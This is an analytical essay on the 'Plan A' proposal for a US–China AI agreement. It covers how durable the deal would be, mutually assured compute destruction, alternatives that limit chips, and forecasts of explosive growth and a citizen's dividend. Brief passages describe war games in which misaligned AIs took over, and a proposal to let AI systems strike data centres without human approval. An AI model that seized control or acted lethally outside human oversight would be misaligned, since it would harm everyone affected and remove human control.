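A government might also cheat in its monitored data centres, where it has far more chips. Kokotajlo says that a company audited once a month could do as it liked between visits. Plan A would instead publish logs of research activity as it happened, so that rival companies and foreign governments could raise the alarm at once.

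### How long the deal would last

According to *Plan A*, the deal could easily fail after both governments had signed it. "Deal Decline", a supplement by one of the authors, estimates the chance that it would collapse or weaken significantly within ten years, which Friedman gives as roughly 48 percent. A co-author's post, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, rounds the estimate to 50 percent and describes such a failure as a bigger danger than covert projects.

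If the risk were the same every year, a 48 percent chance of failure over ten years would mean about 6 percent a year. The deal would then have a 51 percent chance of failing in the eleven years to 2040, about 80 percent in 25 years and 96 percent in 50. This is why the authors are reluctant to recommend a long halt. The risk probably changes from year to year, however. Kokotajlo argues that each year of growth gives both countries more to lose from a breakdown, but a war over Taiwan or a new president who likes AI could end the deal at any time.

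Among Alexander's precedents, the first START treaty was in force from 1994 to 2009 and New START from 2011 to 2026, but New START effectively ended earlier. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, after which the Atlantic Council (2026) calls the treaty a "hollow shell". The Iran agreement failed because the United States left it in 2018 under a new president.

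The legal form of an agreement strongly affects how easily a new president can leave it. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studied 128 arms control agreements, notes that negotiators made the Iran deal a political agreement so that it would not need the US Senate's approval. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* considers legally binding treaties the most stable form because governments find them comparatively difficult to leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 shaped American missile defence policy for more than two decades before the United States withdrew in 2002. But a binding treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, and states often sign treaties without ratifying them. The Alva Myrdal Centre counts 33 that have done so with the Arms Trade Treaty.

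Kokotajlo imagines something less formal than a treaty, closer to the Allies' planning in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials in each government constantly in touch. This arrangement could adapt to new discoveries much faster, but it would depend heavily on the two presidents, so their successors could abandon it more easily.

Plan A gives the agreement an even chance of lasting ten years, which seems reasonable even though older nuclear treaties lasted longer. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years, and the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles lasted 31, although its commission never resolved the complaints of cheating. Those treaties limited weapons that neither side wanted to use and whose value changed slowly, whereas the value of breaking an AI agreement would rise every year as chips and methods improved.

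### What would be left if it collapsed

A failed deal could leave the world in more danger than no deal, because companies could then race using all the chips they had added while the deal was in force. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson compares these chips to dry tinder that a city piles up while holding off a fire.

He calculates the effect from the AI Futures Project's own figures. The world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks after a collapse in 2033 (5 × 5 = 25 times faster), and less than a day after a collapse in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

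Methods would also accumulate. Companies would publish dangerous algorithms that regulators had banned, and a government that broke the deal could immediately use them all. Many more companies and countries would have enough chips to try. Anyone who feared that another project was about to start would be tempted to start their own first.

How much this matters depends on the danger without a deal. Davidson notes that if an unrestrained race is 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, a faster race can hardly be worse. But if the risk is only 10 percent, because a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, building the chips could create a new danger.

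Davidson also worries about who would win if the deal collapsed. If the new data centres were still intact, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States and would know all the same algorithms. He fears this could end in a single global dictatorship, though he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

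Plan A's answer is mutually assured compute destruction, under which each country can destroy the data centres that the other has built since signing, so that these do not outlast the deal. This resembles an argument by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) that countries will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate AI, and that the threat of sabotage will deter such attempts. They describe deterrence without an agreement, whereas under Plan A the two countries would agree to make their new data centres vulnerable.

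Plan A proposes using two methods together to enforce the deal. Chips could be made to stop working unless they regularly received a coded message from the rival country. Because either side might find a way around the codes, the United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites, and the staff would wreck the chips before they left. Both countries would then fall back on a smaller reserve of chips, called cold storage, set aside in roughly the proportions that existed before the deal.

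Putting each country's data centres far from home is meant to limit escalation. If American data centres were in northern Virginia, China could destroy them only by firing missiles at the outskirts of Washington. The co-author's post adds that sites far from the rival would make it more likely that the two armies would fight over them, or that nobody would bother to destroy them. Kokotajlo admits that even the preferred arrangement could lead to a world war. Mongolia borders only China and Russia, so American chips and engineers would have to cross the land or airspace of one of them, and China could obstruct the sites without openly breaking the deal. American troops would have to enter an ally's territory, with or without its permission, to seize Chinese data centres in Canada.

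*To MAIM or not to MAIM*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the AI race already gives countries more reason to strike a competitor's AI infrastructure first, and that the deterrence Hendrycks and colleagues describe is unrealistic. It recommends making AI systems harder to destroy. Plan A makes them easier to destroy, which can be safe only if neither government sees an advantage in striking early.

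One critic suggests that China could gain by destroying everyone's AI chips if its economy came to depend on them less than America's did. The plan's own figures suggest that the United States could be tempted too. It would have less than twice as much compute as China before the destruction, but ten times as much afterwards, when only the chips in cold storage were left. The same critic notes that radar can detect a nuclear launch, whereas identifying a dangerous AI project would depend on experts who often disagree. A government might therefore suspect that its rival would destroy the chips for some reason other than stopping a dangerous project.

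Davidson doubts that a country would destroy its rival's data centres if the rival cheated. Countries avoid starting a nuclear war because they expect the enemy to fire back. By the same logic, if the United States broke the AI deal, China would hesitate to destroy American data centres because the United States would destroy China's in return. China would also suffer more than the United States, since its share of the remaining chips would fall.

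The earlier calculation shows how much this hesitation matters. Let c be the chance that the victim, having detected the cheating, actually destroys the chips. If the victim holds back, the cheater keeps its gain, so cheating pays when

(1 − dc) × G > dc × L

If the chance of detecting a violation (d) is 0.7 and the other government is certain to respond, cheating is worthwhile only when the gain exceeds 2.3 times the loss. If the chance of a response (c) is only 0.5, the gain needed drops to about half the loss. Even excellent inspectors would not deter cheating if the other government was unwilling to act on what they found.

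The economic cost would make any government hesitate. Davidson argues that destroying data centres would not be enough, because a country that kept its chip factories and robots could quickly build more. The rival would therefore need to be able to destroy those too, and carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy. He cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against export controls as a small example of the resistance to expect. Delay would also be dangerous. If a government took a few days to decide, the intelligence explosion might already be over, or the cheater might have copied its model somewhere safe.

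Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that destroying another country's chips should have enormous consequences for the country that does it, because otherwise countries would do it over tariffs. They would then do it only to stop something they feared more. If a rival's project was worrying but probably safe, they would protest and then let it go ahead. He thinks this would still be much better than the present race, because everyone would have had years to study the risks. The argument works only if governments judge the danger correctly, and he considers mistakes by regulators the most likely way for Plan A to fail.

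As a possible fix, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation, which would make the threat more believable. But an automatic response to a single false alarm would destroy the economy the deal was supposed to protect.

### What other countries would get

The deal would start with two countries, but Kokotajlo doesn't think it could stay limited to them. Other countries own important parts of the chip supply chain, and some will build their own AI. Alexander describes the countries that join the Consortium as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules and in return get data centres on their territory, a share of the wealth and access to the AIs.

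Hosting data centres would also give a country power, because it could seize or destroy them itself. Kokotajlo thinks Mongolia, which has almost no AI industry, might ask to own part of the data centres and see what the chips were doing. Canada may be harder to persuade. One commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres there, especially if Canada were chosen because the United States could easily attack it. Kokotajlo replies that if Canada refused, the two governments could find another host.

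Alexander writes that including these countries isn't strictly necessary because none of them can do much with AI. That may be true in 2029, but by 2040 the scenario gives them 45 percent of the world's compute, more than either superpower. They would be unlikely to accept having no real votes by then, and the critic doubts that Washington or Beijing would let them cast the deciding vote.

They would also complicate the threat of destruction. Davidson writes that if Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could no longer destroy all of Europe's chips alone and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could then run an intelligence explosion together, and the United States could not stop them.

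### Limiting the chips instead

Davidson would reverse the plan by having governments ban new data centres and chip factories while letting AI become more capable slowly through better algorithms. If the deal collapsed, a racing country would first have to build extra chips, which takes time. He also argues that this order keeps more options open, because governments can allow more chips later but will find it very hard to destroy vast numbers they have already built.

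Better algorithms could leak to covert projects, so Davidson suggests favouring methods that work only with huge amounts of compute, or designing software that runs badly on chips outside the monitored data centres. Kokotajlo calls the proposal "a very reasonable alternative" and says he would be very happy with a version of it. He still prefers to add chips, partly because he expects more safety methods to fail on a new kind of AI than on a larger version of an old one.

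A ban on new chips, as a remedy for a collapse of the agreement, could make an agreement less likely because it would be harder for China to accept. It would fix the American advantage at around ten to one, unless the United States also destroyed or handed over some of its existing chips. Plan A lets China close most of the gap without taking any chips from American companies.

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would restrict both chips and algorithms, so if it collapsed, there would be fewer new methods to exploit. Plan A's co-author gives a simple slowdown, with harsh compute limits and no exception for safety research, a 50 percent chance of leading to a great future, compared with 95 percent for a well-executed Plan A and 20 percent for no slowdown. These are his rough guesses, and the 95 percent assumes ten years of good execution, which is doubtful by the team's own estimate.

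In two of the war games, the players limited compute without finding out what companies were using it for, and made little progress on alignment over several years. A new administration then lifted the limits, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. The lesson may be about secrecy as much as chips, since Davidson's version could keep Plan A's openness.

Krueger (2026), in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, proposes getting rid of the industry that makes the chips. The industry has so few companies that closing it would be quick, but rebuilding it would take a long time, and the chips already in use would gradually wear out. However, the most advanced factories also make processors for phones and ordinary computers, and Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to give up some of their most valuable companies.

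| Approach | What a country could use to race after a collapse | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: add chips, and destroy them if the deal fails | Up to 100 times the compute of 2030 by 2033, if nobody destroys it | Governments must be willing to wreck their own economies |
| Davidson: ban new chips, improve algorithms slowly | The chips of 2030, with better algorithms | Algorithms leak, and China stays far behind in chips |
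| Scher and colleagues: halt more capable AI | Existing chips, with few new algorithms | Both governments must keep up the halt, possibly for decades |
| Krueger: dismantle the chip industry | Existing chips, until they wear out | Ordinary electronics need the same factories |

Davidson leans towards starting with algorithms but isn't sure which approach is safer, and he suspects the AI Futures Project isn't sure either. His argument for keeping options open is good as long as nobody knows whether governments would destroy their own data centres. Under all three alternatives, the two governments would lose much of the economic growth that is their incentive to sign Plan A.

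## The economic growth the plan expects

Although Plan A slows AI down, its predicted economic growth is far faster than any large country has ever had. In the scenario, real output grows by about 50 percent in 2032. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, US growth then rises to a bit over 80 percent a year in 2033 and stays there until 2039, despite heavy restrictions on what companies may build. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, give about 85 percent for 2032–33. At that rate an economy doubles in less than 14 months, compared with 35 years at 2 percent growth.

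The forecast for the whole world is similar. A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70 percent a year. The average person's real wealth rises by the same factor because the population barely grows and governments share out the gains.

Alexander gives higher numbers on Astral Codex Ten. He mentions triple-digit growth, and one of his examples of what could happen without limits has the US economy growing by 150 percent a year. Under the deal, countries hold growth to one doubling a year, or 100 percent.

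Rodriguez and Cox report that in the scenario only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, compared with about half today. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes the scenario's figure of 60 million AI agents in about 2033, working without a break at 20 times human speed. An employee works about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so each agent would do the work of nearly 90 people. Together they would do the work of more than five billion full-time employees, more than the world's entire workforce.

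The AI Futures Project published an economic model with the plan, in two supplements and an interactive "Economic Growth Explorer". In the model, AIs learn to do most tasks, robots replace almost all human labour, and machines then build more machines. In its list of further work for *Plan A*, the team concedes that its members are not economists and calls the model "relatively scrappy". Most economists expect much less growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

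### How machines could speed up growth

Tom Davidson, who later wrote the "dry tinder" critique for Forethought, made this argument before Plan A existed, in the 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that wanted to know whether AI might transform the world this century. Strong economic reasons to expect growth of about 3 percent a year until 2100 would have ruled that out, but Davidson found none. He defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, and judged it plausible by 2100 but far from certain.

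Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900. Growth had slowly accelerated over the previous ten thousand years. Davidson explains the acceleration with a loop in which more output fed more people, who produced more goods and ideas. The loop broke in the late 19th century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Machines that could do people's work would restore it, because an economy can build machines much faster than it can raise workers.

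Trammell and Korinek's survey of economic models distinguishes two ways AI could raise economic growth. If AI does the work of production, capital can "self-replicate", and if it does research, capital can "self-improve". They conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates AI development, automation and investment together, and includes the extra cost of expanding quickly.

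A short formula describes self-replication:

growth = s × (Y / K) − δ

Here s is the share of output that people reinvest, Y is a year's output, K is the value of the machines, buildings and other capital that produce it, and δ is the share of that capital that wears out each year. The formula gives the growth rate of capital. Output grows at the same rate as long as each new machine produces as much as the ones before it.

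Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, so s is 0.2. If capital is worth about three years' output, Y / K is 0.33. If 5 percent of capital wears out each year, growth is 0.2 × 0.33 − 0.05, or 1.7 percent. These are round numbers, but the result is close to actual US growth. Three quarters of the investment only replaces worn-out capital.

In today's economy, investing more would raise growth only temporarily. If Americans reinvested 40 percent of output, the formula gives growth of 8 percent, but there would soon be too few workers for the new factories, and output per unit of capital (Y / K) would fall. In a fully automated economy, part of the investment would go into robots and chips that did the work, so Y / K would stay level however fast the economy grew.

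### How fast an automated economy could double

The best analysis of this that Plan A's writers know of is a series by Damon Binder, a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts from government tables that record what every industry buys from every other. For example, an aluminium smelter buys electricity, ore and machining, and an aircraft maker buys aluminium. Other tables list the equipment and buildings each industry needs.

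Binder takes the US tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and replaces all workers with robots and computer chips. He uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which the system could reproduce itself. If it reinvests everything, output doubles roughly every year. The calculation assumes no new technology beyond what is needed to replace the workers.

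In the formula, this means s is 1 and growth is 100 percent. If we assume for illustration that 10 percent of the capital wears out each year, Y / K has to be 1.1. The capital then produces output equal to its own value in about 11 months, compared with three years today. One reason for the difference is that today's capital includes houses and offices, while Binder's automated economy consists mostly of factories, machinery and power plants. The table keeps Y / K at 1.1 and varies s, the share reinvested.

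| Economy | Share reinvested | Output per unit of capital | Depreciation | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States today | 20% | 0.33 | 5% | 1.7% |
| Fully automated | 20% | 1.1 | 10% | 12% |
| Fully automated | 50% | 1.1 | 10% | 45% |
| Fully automated | 100% | 1.1 | 10% | 100% |

At 45 percent growth a year, the economy doubles in about 22 months, close to the 20 months that Binder gives for an economy that reinvests half its output. In this example, automation without extra saving raises growth only to 12 percent, and the rest comes from reinvesting most of the output in machines. Plan A's 85 percent growth would require reinvesting about 86 percent of output, unless better technology made the machines more productive. The plan expects much better technology, and Binder thinks methods would not stay the same beyond a few doublings.

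His result does not depend much on the price of robots. A robot that cost $30,000 and replaced labour worth $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of round-the-clock work. Robots and chips are a small part of the automated economy's output, so even a tenfold increase in their cost would barely slow it. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time but leave it well under two years. Energy constrains growth more. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would push the doubling time closer to two years.

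Not every task has to be automated, either. If people were still needed for one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short.

However, growth would start slowly. In a second model, with 71 sectors, Binder finds that total production takes several years to double after AI becomes able to do all human cognitive work, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. In this model, electricity supply doubles in about four years and then again in another two.

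This is hard to reconcile with the first years of Plan A's forecast. In the scenario, AI does not match top experts in every field until 2035, but the economy grows by 50 percent in 2032 and by more than 80 percent in 2033. Early growth could be faster if AI replaced most workers before it matched the best ones, or if new inventions sped up construction. Even so, Binder's figures support the plan's growth rates much better for the late 2030s than for 2032 and 2033.

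Binder measures physical output, such as tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity, rather than GDP. If machines made nearly everything, prices would change so much that GDP would be hard to interpret. Plan A's best-known economic figure, the citizen's dividend, is hard to interpret for the same reason.

### The citizen's dividend

People without jobs would need another source of income. The economist Restrepo has modelled growth under AI that can do all human work. In his model, wages tend towards the cost of the compute that could do the same job, labour's share of national income tends towards zero, and output growth comes from growth in compute.

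Plan A raises money from compute and robots. The governments limit how much compute and how many robots each country may have, and companies buy tradable permits for them. The US government pays most of the proceeds to all American adults as a citizen's dividend. According to the passages quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, the US limits in 2032 are 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

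These figures are roughly consistent with a dividend of $45,000 in the same year. If the number of robots has quadrupled since 2031, 60 million of them are new, and their permits bring in $12 trillion, not counting any income from compute permits. Paying $45,000 to each of about 270 million adults costs about the same. Companies would have good reason to buy the permits, since at Binder's labour costs a $30,000 robot with a $200,000 permit would earn back the cost of both in about 46 weeks. The reviewer expects permits to cost even more.

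The published figures for later years disagree:

| Year | Dividend per person, as Alexander gives it | Dividend per person, as Benzinga reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | Not yet begun | $45,000 |
| 2033 | $25,000 | No figure |
| 2035 | $1.6 million | $1 million |
| 2040 | No figure | $10 million |

Alexander's dividend rises 64-fold between 2033 and 2035, while output growing at 85 percent a year would rise only 3.4-fold in two years. The dividend can grow faster because the government ties it to compute, and the deal lets production of compute grow fourfold each year. Two years of that growth multiply compute by 16. The remaining fourfold increase would require each unit of compute to buy four times as much, as it would if the prices of other goods halved each year relative to compute. Alternatively, if the first figure is for the start of 2033 and the second for the end of 2035, three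 years of fourfold growth in compute would produce the full 64-fold rise.

All these sums are adjusted for falling prices. If the government paid someone $10,000 in cash and prices had fallen by three quarters, the payment would count as $40,000, because it would buy what $40,000 buys now. Governments tie many pensions to consumer prices, but the plan does not do this with the dividend. If it did, the cash payment would shrink as goods became cheaper, and recipients would stay at the living standards of 2033 while the economy grew.

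The later dividend figures are so large that it is doubtful the country could afford them, although Astral Codex Ten calls the dividend "very easy to afford". The United States now produces about $32 trillion a year. If output grew by 3 percent a year until 2031, by 50 percent in 2032 and by 85 percent in each of the next three years, it would reach about $350 trillion in 2035 at today's prices. A dividend of $1 million for every adult would cost $270 trillion, or 77 percent of that output, and one of $1.6 million would cost $430 trillion, more than the country produced. Part of the discrepancy may come from the price adjustment. If consumer goods fell in price much faster than machines, measuring the dividend in consumer goods would overstate its share of the economy.

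Spending a dividend of this size would also slow growth, because less output would be left to reinvest. If people spent half of a dividend worth 77 percent of output, no more than about 62 percent of output would remain for reinvestment. With Binder's figures, the formula then gives growth of 58 percent. To keep growth above 80 percent, Americans would have to save most of the money, or technology would have to make capital much more productive.

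Séb Krier, a critic who works at an AI company, doubts that permits could pay for all this and objects to "state-administered scarcity rents". One of the plan's authors argues in a discussion under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that tradable permits are the "maximally libertarian" way to limit growth. The response itself predicts that AI companies will remain the biggest winners from automation, even though publishing their research would cut their profits. The dividend depends on how much a permit would be worth, which neither side establishes.

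Recipients would also depend on their government for income, and could lose their influence over it. Binder points out that rulers have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some influence over them. Rulers who live on oil money can often ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. A dividend would keep people fed but would not restore the influence they had as workers.

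People in other countries would get much less than Americans. Benzinga reports that the United States would at first pay an average of $1,200 a year to each of about 4 billion adults abroad, excluding China, which would have its own boom. That is about a fortieth of the first American dividend. By 2035 the payment would reach $10,000, compared with $1 million for Americans.

### What happens if one country grows faster

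Fast growth makes small differences between countries dangerous. Alexander's example has the United States growing by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent. If the two economies began at the same size, America's would be 1.25 times as large as China's after one year (2.5 / 2) and about 9.3 times as large after ten (1.25^10). At that point, Alexander writes, it "could easily crush its rival". At the growth rates of today's rich countries, the difference is harmless. A country that grows by 3 percent a year gains only 10 percent in ten years on one that grows by 2 percent.

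Starting late would have a similar effect. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) models a world in which automation keeps getting cheaper, growth keeps accelerating, and other economies follow the leading ones after a fixed delay. With a two-year delay, the leading economy is 6 percent larger than a follower if both grow 3 percent a year, and 3.4 times as large if they grow 85 percent a year. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles yearly, a two-year head start means four times the production.

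A government could turn that production into weapons without more workers to make them or many soldiers to use them. The country falling behind would therefore have a reason to leave the deal, or to attack, while it was still strong enough. Data centre inspections would not prevent this, since both countries could obey every rule about AI training and still grow at very different rates.

Limiting both countries to one doubling a year would help but would not keep them level. If one grew at the full 100 percent a year and the other at 70 percent, the faster one would still grow fivefold relative to the other in ten years. The two countries therefore also have to agree on how many machines each may have.

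### Monitored economic zones

Plan A confines AI-run industry to special economic zones, which all the countries in the deal monitor much as they monitor data centres. Robots and compute both need permits, and their total production may grow no more than fourfold a year. Inspectors in the zones can see how many machines the other side has and what it is making with them.

The zones also guard against dangerous products. A laboratory that can cure cancer could use some of the same technology to make biological weapons or mirror life. Mirror life would be organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules, and immune systems might not recognise them. Alexander adds that the zones would keep 200-storey factories away from people's gardens.

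The fourfold limit cannot last. If the number of American robots quadrupled every year from 80 million in 2032, it would pass five trillion by 2040, or about 15,000 for each American. Robots and chips start as a small part of the economy, which is the only reason they can quadruple while total output less than doubles. The two governments would have to keep tightening the limit, and each time they would have to decide again how to divide the permits.

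*Plan A by AI 2040* expects robots to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. The United States would object to limits based on the number of robots each country already has, because China has more. A limit per person would reduce China's lead, but it isn't an obvious compromise either, because China has about four times as many people. If the United States could have 80 million robots, China could have more than 300 million.

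Domestic politics could make agreement even harder. The reviewer imagines Democrats demanding strict limits to protect jobs and Republicans demanding loose ones to create wealth. He also expects a large shock to employment by about 2031, before the scenario's limits take effect. American voters might then demand limits on robots while China's government felt less pressure to match them. He would leave robots out of the original deal and negotiate a separate agreement a year or two later. Waiting would carry little risk at first, because a country with few robots could not quickly rebuild its chip factories if the deal collapsed.

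Even if the governments agreed on a number, they would have to decide what to count. According to the list of further work for *Plan A*, chips can easily be compared by the number of operations they perform, but robots have no natural measure of performance. Binder expects many robots to look nothing like people, including robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes. If each machine needed one permit whatever its size, companies would build fewer, larger machines, and a country could expand its industry greatly without exceeding its limit. The list includes finding a better way to measure robots, or another policy that would limit growth without counting them.

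The zones would be harder to inspect than data centres, because their factories would make almost everything. The same robots and materials can produce farm drones or military ones, and an inspector might have to follow the finished drones to find out which they are. Machines that cook, drive and build houses also have to work where people live. If they counted towards the limit, inspectors would need to track them outside the zones. If they didn't, a country could keep a large reserve of robots in its cities and move them into factories when the deal broke down.

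## Whether the growth is likely, and whether the plan needs it

Most economists, including some who are optimistic about AI, expect slower growth than Plan A forecasts. Moll and Imas call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think the explosion in its capabilities has already begun. They still consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline for rich countries. Plan A's fastest growth, from 2032 to 2039, falls within those 15 years.

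Moll and Imas advise people to ask first how much richer a country will be in 15 years, and then work out the growth rate. Doubling income in that time takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold increase takes 16.6 percent. In Plan A, growth of 50 percent in 2032 and a little over 80 percent in each of the next seven years would make the US economy roughly 100 times as large in eight years.

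### Five conditions for rapid growth

Moll and Imas accept that economic theory allows this kind of growth, but argue that five conditions would all have to hold in practice.

Companies throughout the economy would have to automate quickly. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, told a Kent Clark Center panel that AI applications take time to perfect and that complex organisations take time to adopt them. If AI could eventually double output, growth would be about 15 percent a year if adoption took 5 years, but 3.5 percent if it took 20. Electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity, according to research summarised in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025).

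People would also have to keep spending heavily on what machines make. When a product becomes very cheap, people usually spend a smaller share of their income on it and more on things machines can't supply, which economists call the Baumol effect. Suppose automated industries grow by 50 percent a year and the rest of the economy by 2 percent. If people split their spending equally between the two, the whole economy grows by 26 percent. Once automated products become so cheap that they take only a tenth of spending, the economy grows by less than 7 percent, even though the machines are improving as fast as before. Moll and Imas expect spending to shift towards messy jobs, services in which customers want a human being, and goods that need scarce physical inputs.

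Somebody has to buy the extra output, and people who lose their jobs to AI have less to spend. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, concludes that this probably wouldn't make the economy shrink but could push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts. He adds that governments have ways to counteract this effect. Plan A's dividend would be one, because it would give people money whether or not they had work.

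To grow as fast as Plan A assumes, the economy would have to avoid AI-driven cyberattacks that destroyed much of the gain, and AI would have to speed up technology enormously by automating research. Speeding up technology that much may be difficult because ideas are getting harder to find. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the US think tank EIG, notes that inventors' share of the workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth lagged. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate that about 32 percent more resources for research would raise the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. They call their estimates for research a likely lower bound because the model omits some ways research and automation speed each other up.

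The five conditions are related, since AI good enough to automate most work would probably also be good at research. If each had a 70 percent chance of holding, treating them as independent would give only a 17 percent chance that all five hold, which is too pessimistic. Binder's automated economy also doubles about every year without further inventions, which suggests that explosive progress in research isn't strictly necessary.

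Moll has bet on his view. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Moll and Ho lose if real US output per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15 percent above the highest level reached a year or more earlier. A rebound from a recession therefore doesn't count. The bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20 percent, so presumably Moll and Ho think the chance is lower and the other three think it is higher. If the growth that Plan A predicts for 2032 happens, Moll and Ho will lose a year before the bet's deadline.

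### How much a bottleneck matters

A bottleneck is a step that machines can't speed up. Suppose a drug takes three years of laboratory research and seven years of trials in patients. Even if AI reduced the research time to zero, the drug would still take seven years, so a company could develop only about 1.4 times as many drugs per decade.

For a whole economy, the limit also depends on how easily people can use more of one thing in place of another. If machines did a fraction f of all tasks at no cost, and the workers they replaced moved to the remaining tasks, output could rise by a factor of

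(1 / (1 − f))^(1 / (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily the product of one task can replace that of another. At σ = 0, no replacement is possible, as with the drug. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, though published estimates range from below one to above one. The default setting in GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation and growth, works out at about 0.6.

| Share of tasks automated | Highest possible output at σ = 0 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.6 |
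|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times today's | 2 times | 2.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 5.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 320 times |

If machines took over half of all tasks in ten years, output could grow by about 7 percent a year at σ = 0, 15 percent at 0.5 and 19 percent at 0.6. Much of the dispute about growth therefore depends on the value of σ, which economists have measured poorly. For output to grow a hundredfold in eight years, as Plan A assumes, machines would have to take over about 90 percent of tasks at σ = 0.5 and 99 percent at σ = 0. The real limits on growth are lower than these figures imply, because machines cost money and take time to build.

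### Replies to the sceptics

Binder complains that economists have mostly avoided asking what happens once AI can do all cognitive work. He cites a well-known estimate that AI will add about 1 percent to US output over a decade, which he says "essentially" holds AI at its 2023 level throughout. This is a fair criticism of that estimate, but not of Moll and Imas, who assume AI will become far more capable.

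A better reply to Moll and Imas is that services people want from other people would form a shrinking part of the economy. Imas faced this argument in a June 2026 debate with the economist Philip Trammell on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A barista spends part of her wages on goods made by machines, but machines don't pay for a human barista. Money therefore leaves the human economy, while much of the machine economy can trade with itself. If factories mostly built more factories, total output could grow quickly even if consumers spent most of their money on services from other people.

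Other critics question economists' reliance on history. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation raises growth by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines, but the tasks left to people, which they call weak links, hold the rest back. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that they fit their model to more than 40 years of data, even though the way the economy works may have changed in the last three to five years. He also points out that the model treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself.

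Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weighed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found that none decisively ruled it out. Moll and Imas agree that explosive growth is possible. The sceptics have the stronger case on timing, because the replies to them explain why an automated economy could grow very fast, but not why companies would have automated enough of it by 2032. Plan A also slows the development of the AI needed for that automation.

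### What the models and surveys predict

Many economists estimate AI's effect on productivity with the same simple formula:

productivity gain = labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × share of that work done with AI × saving

Korinek and colleagues illustrate the formula with 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, which gives a gain of about 3 percent by 2030. The last number is a logarithm and corresponds to a cost reduction of 36 percent. With the same labour share, Acemoglu's inputs of 20 percent of tasks, 23 percent of that work and a saving of 27 percent give about 0.7 percent over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with different inputs. Their median estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his annual rate.

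Korinek and colleagues build a fuller model around this formula and use it to compare three scenarios for the United States up to 2030. Without AI, the economy would grow by 2 percent a year.

- In the modest scenario, output in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, and unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point.
- In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 percent of all work covered by the model's tasks, and output is 8.3 percent higher. This exceeds the 3 percent productivity gain because companies also invest in more machines.
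- In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and output is 32 percent higher. Workers receive 45 percent of national income, down from 60 percent today, and almost a fifth of the cognitive workforce has no job.

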